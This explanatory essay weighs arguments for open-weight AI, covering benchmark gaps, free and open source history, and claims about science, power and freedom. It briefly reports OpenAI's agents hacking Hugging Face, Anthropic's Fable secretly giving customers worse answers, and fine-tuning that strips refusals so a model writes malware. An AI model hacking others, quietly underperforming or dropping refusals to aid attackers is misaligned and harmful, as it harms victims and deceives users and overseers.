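# Why people advocate open-weight AI, and whether critics are right to call it naive ideology

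## What are open-weight models, and what does it mean to call support for them an ideology?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, starts its list of important releases with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China have since released their own, and so have OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed. People defend the practice on grounds of science, freedom, competition and security. Some critics call that defence an ideology, by which they variously mean that it takes something for granted, that it benefits from the good reputation of open source software, that it makes somebody money, or that its holders would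 keep it whatever happened.

### Weights, and what people can do with them

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. The developer sets the weights through training, which involves running enormous amounts of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusting the weights slightly to improve its predictions for that batch. The program that does the multiplication is short and fairly standard, so the weights account for most of what makes one model better than another. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026, has 744 billion weights, according to the news site Forkast. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, far too much for a laptop's memory but manageable for a company that rents a few AI servers.

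ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Users reach these through a website, an app or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another), and the weights stay on machines that the developer or a partner controls. The developer can therefore screen requests, change or retire the model, and close an account. It can't do any of this to someone running a downloaded copy of an open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, lists the benefits of open models: users can host the model privately, send no data back to its maker, pay only for computing, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw.

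An incident in July 2026 shows how this can be useful. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models, and Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to analyze the logs. The team first tried closed models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code. The filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company.

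An attacker can download the same file. Much of the difference between helpful and harmful uses comes from fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts, while an attacker might fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing to write malware. This is possible because refusals are a product of training and, as AISI notes, people with the weights can often reverse them easily. The developer cannot stop either user or recall the copies.

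Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It doesn't require the other model's weights, so a company can distil a closed model by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the replies. Closed labs accuse the makers of some open models of having done this. Artzi (2026) notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that some people doubt the recent accusations while others find evidence for them.

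A fully open model comes with its training code and training data as well as its weights. Examples are Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that a developer who suspects a model would be safer without Reddit posts in its training data cannot remove them from an open-weight model, or even see whether they are there. A scientist who wants to know how far the model's answers repeat its training text has no training text to compare them with, and someone who suspects that the model does well on a test because the answers were in its data cannot check. Marcus likens an open-weight release to a cake without the recipe, because the buyer can add icing but cannot change the ingredients.

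The line between open-weight and fully open is not sharp. Marcus counts Nvidia's Nemotron models as true open source. Lambert places them in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of the training data.

### Where open models stand in late 2026

More than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) were open-weight in 2025, according to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, a summary of work by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. But closed models held the first eight places on one well-known ranking in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

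A common measure of the gap between open and closed models is how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date, because the lag grows until the next release. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier.

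Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average gap of four months in early 2026 on an index of general ability built by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. On hacking skills, AISI found in July that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months before it, whereas open models in 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Three months later, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two hacking tests use different tasks, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

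All of these numbers are uncertain. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the makers of the WeirdML benchmark, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. By that measure, Raschka's three-month gap would be closer to six. The same analysis notes that the gap can also be overstated, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached any given score earlier with unreleased models. The evidence supports little more than saying that open models are some months behind and that the best of them are mostly Chinese. That gap is small enough to give the debate practical stakes, because people may be able to do on their own machines within the year whatever the best closed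 models can do today, for good or harm.

### Four forms of the charge

The mildest version of the ideology charge is that support for open weights rests on an untested assumption. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in *Beyond the binary* that openness is "often treated as a goal in itself", even where the conditions for safe release are "unclear or unproven". It wants developers to decide based on demonstrated safety instead of "ideology or precedent". The assumption would be roughly that open release did more good than harm with software and weaker models, and will continue to do so as models become more capable.

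Advocates can answer critics with evidence or dispute who has the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* does the latter. It calls the proposed restrictions "untested" and argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure can reduce. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't test either policy, so the results of both remain uncertain.

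Part of the case for open weights also rests on values rather than testable claims. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by a neutral writer, says that published weights are the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. Someone who wants that ownership for its own sake can be accused of relying on an untested assumption only if they also make a factual claim, such as that open weights will do little harm to the rest of society.

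Critics also say that the word "open" gives open-weight models the deservedly good reputation of open source software, which the models have not earned. Marcus writes that open-weight "piggybacks" on the good press of open source while offering few of its advantages. The OECD (2025) calls the term "open-source AI" "a misleading legacy". If the critics are right, much popular support rests on the argument that open source has been good for the world, these models are open, and so these models will be good for the world. In that argument, "open" means published source code in the first step and published weights in the second, so the conclusion follows only if the benefits of publishing code carry over to publishing weights.

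The slip is easy to find in practice. Hugging Face described GLM-5.2 as "an open-weight model" in its own account of the July attack. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), reporting the same events, made it an "open-source model". But loose usage does not settle whether the argument fails. Some advantages of open source plainly do survive the change, such as being able to run a program privately and keep it when its maker loses interest. Others, such as reading the source to learn why the program behaves as it does, mostly do not. A critic who presses this charge has to say which benefits are missing and why they matter, a harder job than catching a newspaper in the wrong word. (Which licences and how much data "open source AI" ought to require is a dispute of its own.)

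Self-interest may also explain some of the support for open weights, which more than a hundred companies endorsed in a joint letter in July 2026. Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell who also discloses a job at Google DeepMind, goes through several motives. Nvidia sells chips, and does best when many customers train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Academics, including Artzi, rely on open models for their research. The closed side has motives too, since free models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Artzi thinks self-interest "from all sides" has largely taken over the debate, but still finds important arguments for openness and valid security concerns against it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, directs the charge of self-interest at the leading closed labs, which SiliconANGLE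 (2026) quotes Sacks as saying "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". That description doesn't fit OpenAI well, since Astral Codex Ten lists it among the letter's signatories.

The harshest version of the charge is that people support open weights out of loyalty to a group, so no evidence would change their minds. Astral Codex Ten comes close to this when it describes the coalition as "totally convinced of the righteousness of their cause". Conviction alone is weak evidence for the charge, because people are also totally convinced of things they have checked. How advocates respond to bad news is better evidence. After a run of serious software vulnerabilities came to light in October 2026, Lambert, one of the better-known advocates, published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). One post can't show that the whole movement is open to evidence, but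 someone motivated only by group loyalty would be unlikely to write it.

Some of these accusations attack an argument, by saying that an assumption is untested or that a word changes meaning partway through. If the criticism succeeds, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true and other arguments may support it. Other accusations attack the person, by saying that they profit from a view or hold it out of loyalty, which doesn't affect whether their argument is sound.

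Suppose a chip company's lobbyist tells a parliamentary committee that a hospital can run a downloaded model without patient records leaving the building. The company will sell more chips if the committee believes this, but the claim is true, and an independent engineer could confirm it in an afternoon. Now suppose the lobbyist adds that the company has privately reviewed how its customers use open models and found no serious misuse. Nobody else can see the review, so the committee has only the lobbyist's word and should consider the company's motive when deciding whether to believe it.

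How much it matters depends on whether the lobbyist would have said the same thing had it been false. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Suppose an independent reviewer would report "no serious misuse" nine times in ten if that were true, and one time in ten if it were false. The reviewer's report multiplies the odds that there was no serious misuse by nine. A lobbyist who would report the same thing nine times in ten either way leaves the odds unchanged, so the committee should believe what it believed before. People who treat a proven motive as a refutation mistakenly move towards the opposite view. Loyalty can also make a report less informative. If a hundred people sign a statement because their friends did, their signatures together provide little more evidence than the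 first one.

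## Where did the belief that openness is good come from in software?

Advocates of open models often appeal to the record of open source software, but the people behind that software never agreed on why openness was good. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, argued from 1983 that users have a moral right to share and change their programs. Eric Raymond, another programmer, argued from 1997 that programs get better when many people can read and change them. In 1998 Raymond and some allies adopted the name "open source" to promote the practical argument to companies. The difference matters to the charge of ideology because a closed program that worked better would count against Raymond's argument, but Stallman would still refuse to use it.

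### Stallman and the moral case

When Stallman joined MIT's AI Laboratory in 1971, its programmers let anyone who asked read their source code (the text programmers write) and borrow from it. Stallman recounts in *The GNU Project* that a company called Symbolics hired away nearly all of them in 1981, and that the newer computers came with operating systems that users had to agree not to share. Someone bound by such an agreement had already refused to give the lab the source code for its printer's control program, so nobody there could add the missing features that the lab wanted. In January 1984 Stallman quit MIT so that it could not claim to own his work, and began writing GNU, a complete operating system compatible with the commercial system Unix.

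The project's *Initial Announcement* argued from the golden rule that anyone who likes a program must share it with other people who like it, so signing a licence that forbids sharing is wrong. Stallman (1985), in *The GNU Manifesto*, added an argument from consequences. Charging for permission to use a program keeps some people from using it, although another copy would cost almost nothing, and everyone would be poorer if everyone charged this way.

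That argument depends on the factual assumption that people would still write enough software if they could not restrict its use. Stallman thought they would, for less money, and pointed to the AI lab, where some of the world's best programmers had worked for years on low pay. But he admitted that most of them left when offered a lot of money for equally interesting work. The Manifesto suggested ways to replace the lost income, such as selling support or taxing computers to pay for software. In 1985 nobody could know whether this would be enough.

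The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines free software by four freedoms:

- to run the program for any purpose (freedom 0)
- to study how it works and change it (freedom 1)
- to pass on copies (freedom 2)
- to pass on changed copies (freedom 3)

The four freedoms are numbered from 0 because the project added the freedom to run the program after the other three and thought it too basic to come last. None of the four is about price, and Stallman sold copies of Emacs, a text editor, for $150 a tape. A licence that forbids commercial use fails the definition, as does one that forbids any other use, however harmful, because users must be free to run the program for any purpose.

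A developer can grant these freedoms without most users receiving them. MIT released the X Window System, which draws windows on a screen, under a licence that let people do almost anything with it. Computer companies put it into their own versions of Unix and distributed those under the usual restrictions, so most people who used X could not share or change it. Stallman's remedy was copyleft. The developer keeps the copyright and gives everyone permission to copy, change and redistribute the program, on condition that whoever distributes a version does so on the same terms. Anyone who breaks the condition loses that permission and infringes the copyright. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License, or GPL.

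If a programmer improves the GNU compiler at work, the employer may keep the new version in-house but may not sell it as a closed product. According to the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?*, employers who learn this usually release the improvement "rather than throw it away", and the GNU C++ compiler exists only because of copyleft.

### Raymond and the practical case

By the early 1990s GNU still lacked a working kernel, the core program that divides a computer's memory and processor time among other programs. The Manifesto had explained that part-time volunteers could write most of the rest, because Unix consists of hundreds of small programs that work together in fixed ways, and people could replace them one at a time with little coordination. But Stallman expected the kernel to need "a small, tight group". Then Linus Torvalds, a student in Finland, built a kernel called Linux with help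 from a large and changing crowd of strangers on the internet. In *The Revenge of the Hackers*, Raymond (1999) recalls this as a shock, because GNU's own kernel developers had been failing for a decade.

Raymond gave his explanation in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), which began as a conference talk. Brooks's law, a rule of thumb about large software projects, implied that a project with thousands of contributors should end up with confusion and many bugs, because a team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. That is 45 pairs for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand. Raymond argued that debugging is an exception because testers report to whoever coordinates the project and seldom need to talk to one another. A thousand testers therefore need only about a thousand lines of communication. They also use the program in different ways, so the more testers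 there are, the more likely it is that one of them will find a given bug easy.

The chapter *Release Early, Release Often* claims that, given enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". Raymond's more famous but less careful version is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he named Linus's law. Torvalds objected to an earlier wording, saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

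The claim depends on each tester having some independent chance of finding a bug. If each has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular bug, ten testers have about a 5% chance of finding it between them, and a thousand have a better than 99% chance. But if nobody looks at that part of the program, or everyone who looks has the same blind spot, extra testers add nothing.

Raymond's evidence was thin for so sweeping a slogan. He ran one project of his own, the email program fetchmail, in Torvalds's style and judged it a success. He also argued that if the law were false, Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. That doesn't follow. Linux might have held together because Torvalds was unusually good at the job, or because only capable people bothered to contribute, and Raymond mentions both. The slogan is also hard to refute, since anyone can blame a bug that survives for years on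 too few eyeballs. (Whether it applies to model weights is a further question.)

### The new name

In January 1998 Netscape, whose web browser was losing to Microsoft's, announced that it would publish the browser's source code, and its chief executive credited Raymond's work. Netscape also had a commercial reason. It earned little from the browser, but its server business was much more valuable. If Microsoft's browser took over, Microsoft could change the web's standards until only its own servers worked with them.

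Raymond and others met on 3 February to make the most of the news. They adopted the term "open source", which Christine Peterson had thought of, although the discussion of names fills only about a tenth of the notes, according to the Foresight Institute's *1998*. Six days later Raymond changed "free software" to "open source" in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the only change the essay's revision log records that day. By the end of the month he and Bruce Perens had founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI) to promote and protect the term. According to the OSI (2006), it based its definition of open source on the licensing guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built version of GNU/Linux, and removed the references to Debian. The new term therefore covered almost exactly the same programs as "free software".

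The people involved give different reasons for the change. Raymond writes that they needed "in effect a marketing campaign", because managers associated "free software" with communism and hostility to intellectual property. Peterson, quoted in Belshaw's *The origin of the term 'open source'*, says that the apparent reference to price distracted newcomers, and that the problem was not political. In both accounts, the campaign was meant to win over business. Raymond wanted to reach the heads of the largest companies directly, through the newspapers they read, instead of relying on engineers to persuade their bosses.

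In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman objects that the open source campaign left out ethics. He argues that people who care only about good software will accept a closed program once it works better, while people who care about freedom will refuse it and help build a replacement. More reliable software also does not always serve its users. Some open source supporters proposed developing copy-protection systems in the open, and if this works, users will find the restrictions harder to remove.

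Raymond answered a similar complaint in *Shut Up And Show Them The Code* (1999): "He's right. We do avoid that." He said the disagreement was about tactics. In his view, talk of rights appealed to programmers but put off nearly everyone else, while fourteen months under the new name had brought praise from the press and money from companies. That success is weak evidence that the name helped, because Linux was improving and Netscape was in the news during the same months. Raymond's argument also doesn't address Stallman's main complaint. Stallman agrees that the practical talk brought in users, but complains that it never taught them to defend their freedom.

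### What moved the programmers

The people who wrote the code may not have shared either man's reasons. In 2001 and 2002, Lakhani and Wolf surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects on SourceForge, a site that hosted open-source projects, for *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005). Enjoyment was the strongest motive, especially the feeling of being creative. More than 61% said the project was at least as creative as anything else they had done. Other top motives were needing the software, the intellectual stimulation of writing code and improving their skills.

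Of the contributors Lakhani and Wolf surveyed, 87% reported no direct payment for the project. But 55% had worked on it during their working hours, 38% with a supervisor's knowledge and 17% without. Lakhani and Wolf also counted those whose supervisors knew as paid, which brought paid contributors to about 40% of the sample. They worked 51% more hours on the project than the volunteers did. At the average American programmer's wage, each volunteer contributed about $354 of work a week, and employers contributed about $535 through each paid contributor.

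Stallman notes that a considerable fraction of the developers also said they were motivated by the view that software should be free, although SourceForge did not promote that view. However, only about a third of the people invited took part, and some may have preferred to say they wrote code for fun rather than for a better job, so the ranking of motives is less certain than the precise figures make it look.

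Economists gave more weight to careers. In *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (2000) and *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Lerner and Tirole tried to explain the work without assuming generosity. They argued that programmers contribute when they gain more than they give up. The gains may be immediate, such as wages or a program the contributor needs, or may come later in the contributor's career, because employers can read code written for a public project but usually can't see code written inside another company. Lakhani and Wolf add that companies may pay for such work because they depend on the software or sell services around it.

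The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A programmer can enjoy the work and also get a job through it, and a survey of stated motives can't rule out that career prospects determine who keeps contributing. Motives also change. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (2021), a survey of 242 contributors, found that some social and reputational motives had become more common since the early studies, while learning and intellectual stimulation still mattered. It also found that people who start for outside rewards often come to value the work for its own sake.

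The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman's *Coding Freedom* (2013), based on fieldwork among Debian developers, describes programmers who came for the technology and learned the ethics of free software inside the project, which questioned applicants about its principles before admitting them. Many firmly defended software freedom but refused to connect it to any wider politics. Coleman's account explains how the belief spread but doesn't settle whether it is right. People learn sound ideas from groups too, even if a critic could call the process indoctrination.

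### Earlier charges of ideology

Critics called the movement ideological long before anyone argued about model weights. In *Whence the Source*, Webster (1999) described the quarrel between the two camps as a "battle for ideological control" and called Stallman "impracticably messianic". According to Raymond, corporate leaders dismissed Stallman as a communist. Nikolai Bezroukov called even Raymond's view of software "vulgar Marxist", according to university lecture notes on *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*. That label fits Raymond poorly, since he defended gun rights and helped rename the movement partly to avoid an association with communism.

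The charge of communism had some basis. The GNU Manifesto describes a hoped-for world in which nobody has to work very hard to make a living, and says that low-paying organisations need not do badly "if the high-paying ones are banned". But free software licences must allow sale and commercial use, and by 1999 Raymond was reporting that the same corporate leaders were "lining up" to fund open source.

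In 2001 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, called Linux "a cancer" and said that a company using any open source software would have to make the rest of its software open source. The GPL, the licence Linux uses, does require anyone who distributes a program combined with GPL code to release the whole combination under the GPL. But a company that merely runs Linux, or changes it for private use, does not have to release its code. Stallman answered Microsoft's attacks on the GPL in a speech that year, *Free Software*. He began by thanking Microsoft for the opportunity to speak, then complained that it had called the GPL an open source licence, which credited the open source movement instead of the free software movement.

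Some American agencies briefly considered keeping GPL software out of sensitive systems, according to *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma. The Defense Department commissioned a study from MITRE, a research organisation, which advised against a ban in 2003. Microsoft later changed sides. It bought GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in 2018 and signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights. By then it earned much of its money from renting out computers, many of them running Linux, so its interests had changed too.

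Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, objected to the word "open" in "The Meme Hustler", a 2013 essay in the magazine *The Baffler*. He argued that Tim O'Reilly, the publisher who promoted "open source" to businesses, had helped to replace a debate about users' freedom with one about efficiency. In Morozov's account, "open" then became so vague that it could make almost anything sound good, including governments that publish data without becoming more accountable. Stallman makes part of the same complaint, citing a New York Times article that used "open source" to describe letting a few users test a product early.

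This criticism is well supported as history, since Raymond described his own essay as "memetic engineering" and the campaign as marketing. It is weaker when applied to open source software, because OSI's definition set a test that a licence either passes or fails. People who call a government or a file of weights "open" are using the word without that test.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July 2026 letter published by Nvidia, shows how far the practical argument has displaced the moral one. It opens by crediting "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s with challenging the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. It never mentions free software. Nobody in the 1980s called the movement "open source", and Stallman considers it a mistake to associate GNU with the term. Faster progress was not GNU's main aim either. Stallman writes that GNU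 would have had a social and ethical advantage over Unix even with no technical one.

One of the Manifesto's promises reappears in the letter. Stallman said that users would no longer be at the mercy of a single company that could change their software, and the letter says that customers will not become "locked into a single provider". Stallman thought that every user was owed this, whereas the letter offers it to organisations as a commercial benefit. The success of Linux is good evidence that shared code can be reliable and useful, which supports the letter's case, but it is not evidence that users have a right to such code. By Stallman's standard, even that success is partial, because nearly all versions of GNU/Linux include proprietary programs.

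## What do researchers, developers and civil-liberties advocates want from open weights?

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Lambert gave at least four reasons why people support open models. Some investors and large companies expect to profit from the models, researchers want to study them, and some people fear a future in which a few organisations control powerful AI. Others share the free software movement's concern for freedom and ask why anyone should control the world's most powerful technologies. Lambert calls the list "unorganized" and does not say how many people hold each view. Each reason except profit leads to an argument for open weights, and these arguments depend on quite different facts.

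### Studying the models

Lambert places himself in the scientific camp, along with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years. This camp argues that researchers have to look inside a model and alter it to learn why it behaves as it does. Few researchers can afford to train a capable model, and companies with closed models rarely let outsiders do more than send questions. If all this is true, much of this research will happen only when somebody publishes weights.

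Open weights make it easier for researchers to find flaws such as "glitch tokens". A model reads text in pieces called tokens, from a list that its developers fix before training. Some tokens hardly ever appear in the training text, so the model never learns what to do with them, and a user who types one of these glitch tokens may get nonsense back. Each token has its own set of weights, and the weights of these rarely seen tokens end up similar. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo used this similarity to pick out likely glitch tokens from the weights. Someone using a chat service would have to try the tokens one at a time, and there may be more than 100,000 of them.

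But the weights only suggest that a token was rare in training. Confirming it requires counting how often the token occurs in the training text, which is only possible with a fully open model. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), a developer at Ai2, the maker of Olmo, said this research built on Ai2's published work and started "a whole line of exploration that made our models better".

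Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit that independent researchers founded in 2020 to build a public equivalent of OpenAI's unreleased GPT-3. *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman's statement to a US Senate forum, lists other questions that researchers need the training data to answer, including what makes a model more likely to repeat long passages from that data and whether a model can work out scientific facts that the data never states.

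Biderman's main example of research lost to secrecy is Minerva, a model for mathematics that Google built in 2022 and did not let mathematicians use. EleutherAI set out to reproduce it, and when Biderman mentioned this at a workshop, a dozen academics said thank you afterwards. The example is a weaker argument for open weights than it looks, because Google could have satisfied most of those mathematicians by selling access to Minerva without releasing the weights. Baldur, a later model that Google and several academics built on Minerva, is a better example. The academics lost access when the project ended, which copies of the weights would have prevented.

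Scientists do use open weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, analysed more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights. Because they selected publications of that kind, we can't tell from the number what share of AI research depends on weights, or how much of the work researchers could have done another way.

The argument also depends on researchers being able to run the models that developers release. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that many researchers lack the computers to run a large open-weight model. The argument further depends on findings from open models applying to the closed models that most people use. This is likely for glitch tokens, since closed models also process tokens, but less certain for behaviour that comes from training methods known only inside one company. A closed lab could also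 weaken the whole argument by giving outside researchers much deeper access, though it could later withdraw that access.

Even then, the benefits to science would have to outweigh the harms of release. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper that accompanied one of EleutherAI's early models, says one reason for publishing the model was the hope that researchers in ethics and alignment (making AI do what people intend) would use it. The paper concedes that publication might speed up work on more capable models, but asserts that the benefits are greater. That judgement may have been right for a 2022 model, but the paper gives no estimate to support it.

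### Preventing a concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, worries less about what outsiders can learn than about what insiders can do. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued against a proposal to license the most advanced models. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can misuse a general-purpose model, just as they can misuse a computer or a pen, and its maker cannot prevent this.
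2. A regulator who demands guaranteed safety must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service.
3. Anyone with the full model can do far more than the service's customers can, including building better models faster.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those with full access could become more powerful than any state.
5. Large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation.

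Howard concludes that licensing could make society less safe if AI keeps advancing, which is the case that worries licensing's supporters. If progress stalls, licensing would merely be unnecessary. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI being harmless. It rests on the view, expressed by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

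Howard would regulate risky uses of models rather than restrict the models themselves, and would make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard's follow-up, makes the same distinction between "release", which means giving others the weights and code, and "deployment", which means running a system that uses them. Howard also thought there was time to wait, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Few forecasters would defend that figure now. But the argument about power doesn't depend on the forecast, and faster progress makes the argument more pressing.

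Events in June 2026 support the third step. Anthropic's researchers were using the company's Fable model to automate much of their work on more advanced AI, while built-in safeguards stopped outside customers from doing the same, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. At first, Anthropic's policy allowed Fable to give worse answers without telling the user. Anthropic dropped the secrecy after protests but kept the restriction, according to *open platforms beat power plays*, a commentary in the newsletter The Batch. The US government then restricted exports of Fable and of Mythos, Anthropic's stronger model. These events show a company keeping a valuable use of its model for itself and a government deciding which foreigners could have the model, but they don't show that such advantages end in domination.

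In a response that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, Howard said that if a leading lab wants to slow AI down, it should bar itself from using its best model for AI research and let everyone else have it. Howard himself doesn't want a slowdown, and would rather open up even work on self-improving AI.

Howard argues that controls would give a few companies a dangerous monopoly, but also that controls are futile, because thieves can copy weights and other organisations can train their own models. If others can get the models that easily, the monopoly will not last. Both claims can be true if, as Howard expects, copies reach governments, rich companies and criminals while the law-abiding public gets only the restricted service. But training costs have risen since 2023, when Howard put the price of a leading model at about $100 million, which most governments and any of the world's 2,000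 largest companies could afford. In 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, put it in the billions. Fewer organisations can now train their own models, so controls look less futile and a monopoly looks more likely.

The argument also holds only if spreading powerful models does less harm than concentrating them. Howard thinks it does, because most people are not "Bad Guys" and would use the models to create and protect. The proportion of good people doesn't settle this, because in some fields one attacker may do more damage than a thousand defenders can prevent. *GPT-NeoX-20B* argues that companies and governments rich enough to train a model are "overwhelmingly more likely to do large scale harm" with one than a random individual is. That is plausible, but the comparison leaves out poorer governments and criminal groups that could never have trained the model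 but can get its published weights.

Konwinski makes a more cautious case for openness in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), accepting that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons. Konwinski objects that a handful of companies, however well they mean, now decide who may work on the best models. The paper proposes a research commons, "not openness at all costs". Scientists from many institutions would share top models and enough computing power to work with them, paid for by governments, donors and companies. Konwinski compares this with the internet, which stayed open because a few people chose to build it on shared protocols. The comparison is imperfect because a leading model costs billions to make, while a protocol costs almost nothing to copy and use. Konwinski admits that the commons would not match the largest labs'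 budgets, so it would help independent science more than it would shift the balance of power.

Open models can offset the power of closed labs only if they are nearly as good. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price, though public test scores tend to flatter open models. (Whether weights transfer much power when the chips and customers stay where they are is a separate dispute.)

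### Freedom and privacy

Alex Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which supports activists under authoritarian governments. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Gladstein imagines a dissident who needs an AI's help to plan a protest in one night. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can ask the company for them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. Companies that offer closed models also generally require a credit card from a bank they trust, which billions of people lack. If she runs an open model on her own laptop, her questions stay there. Gladstein concludes that open weights are the only way for dissidents to use AI without exposing themselves to the state.

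For this to work, her laptop has to be secure, since police who have put spyware on it can read whatever she types. Her assistant has to work offline, because searching the web or sending email leaves traces elsewhere. She also has to get the model. Gladstein writes that nobody can stop a person from downloading one, but governments do block websites, and Linåker and colleagues list network firewalls among the obstacles to international work on open models. A copy on a memory stick would get round a block.

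The biggest difficulty is that a model small enough to run on an activist's own machine may not be good enough for the job. Gladstein admits that running AI locally is "still in the early stages" and that models that fit on a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need. Over the past year the foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of prominent activists, and Gladstein has seen activists build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests more securely. This is good evidence that AI helps activists, but it is still partly a hope that open models can give them that help in private.

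Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more general argument about technology in *I support it only if it's open source* (2025). Buterin suggests that people who fear that a new technology will strengthen the powerful could support it on condition that it is open source. Anyone could then use it, learn to produce it, check what it does, and keep it working if its maker goes bankrupt. The alternative is to trust gatekeepers to allow good uses and block bad ones, and Buterin doubts that trustworthy gatekeepers exist. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a large biological weapons programme while belonging to the treaty that banned such weapons.

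Buterin doesn't argue for releasing every AI model, though the essay's title could be read that way. Superintelligent AI is one of the very few technologies Buterin would not push ahead with, along with weapons and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. If a technology would let anyone attack everyone, Buterin advises considering not building it at all. Buterin also wants makers to reveal how they arrived at a product, so releasing weights without the training data would only partly meet this condition.

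Other advocates want freedom from a company's rules as well as from a government's. Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, objects to models that refuse whatever their makers disapprove of, and says that free societies let people take risks for themselves. This is a good argument for allowing risks that fall only on the person taking them. For risks to others, Jeffries says that nobody bans kitchen knives because of stabbings. That comparison is fair only if a model's user can do about as little damage as someone with a knife. The ACLU of Oklahoma, a branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, makes the milder claim that openness has "many advantages for democracy and civil liberties".

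### Where the aims conflict

A scientist, a dissident and an opponent of concentrated power would choose different models. The scientist would often choose a fully open model such as Ai2's Olmo, which is released with its training data. In 2024, Lambert, who was helping to build Olmo, called it research infrastructure in Interconnects' *Why I build open language models* and admitted that Ai2's models usually didn't quite beat Meta's. The dissident has no use for the training data, and the opponent of concentrated power would want a stronger model, because one well behind the best does little to reduce the leading labs' power.

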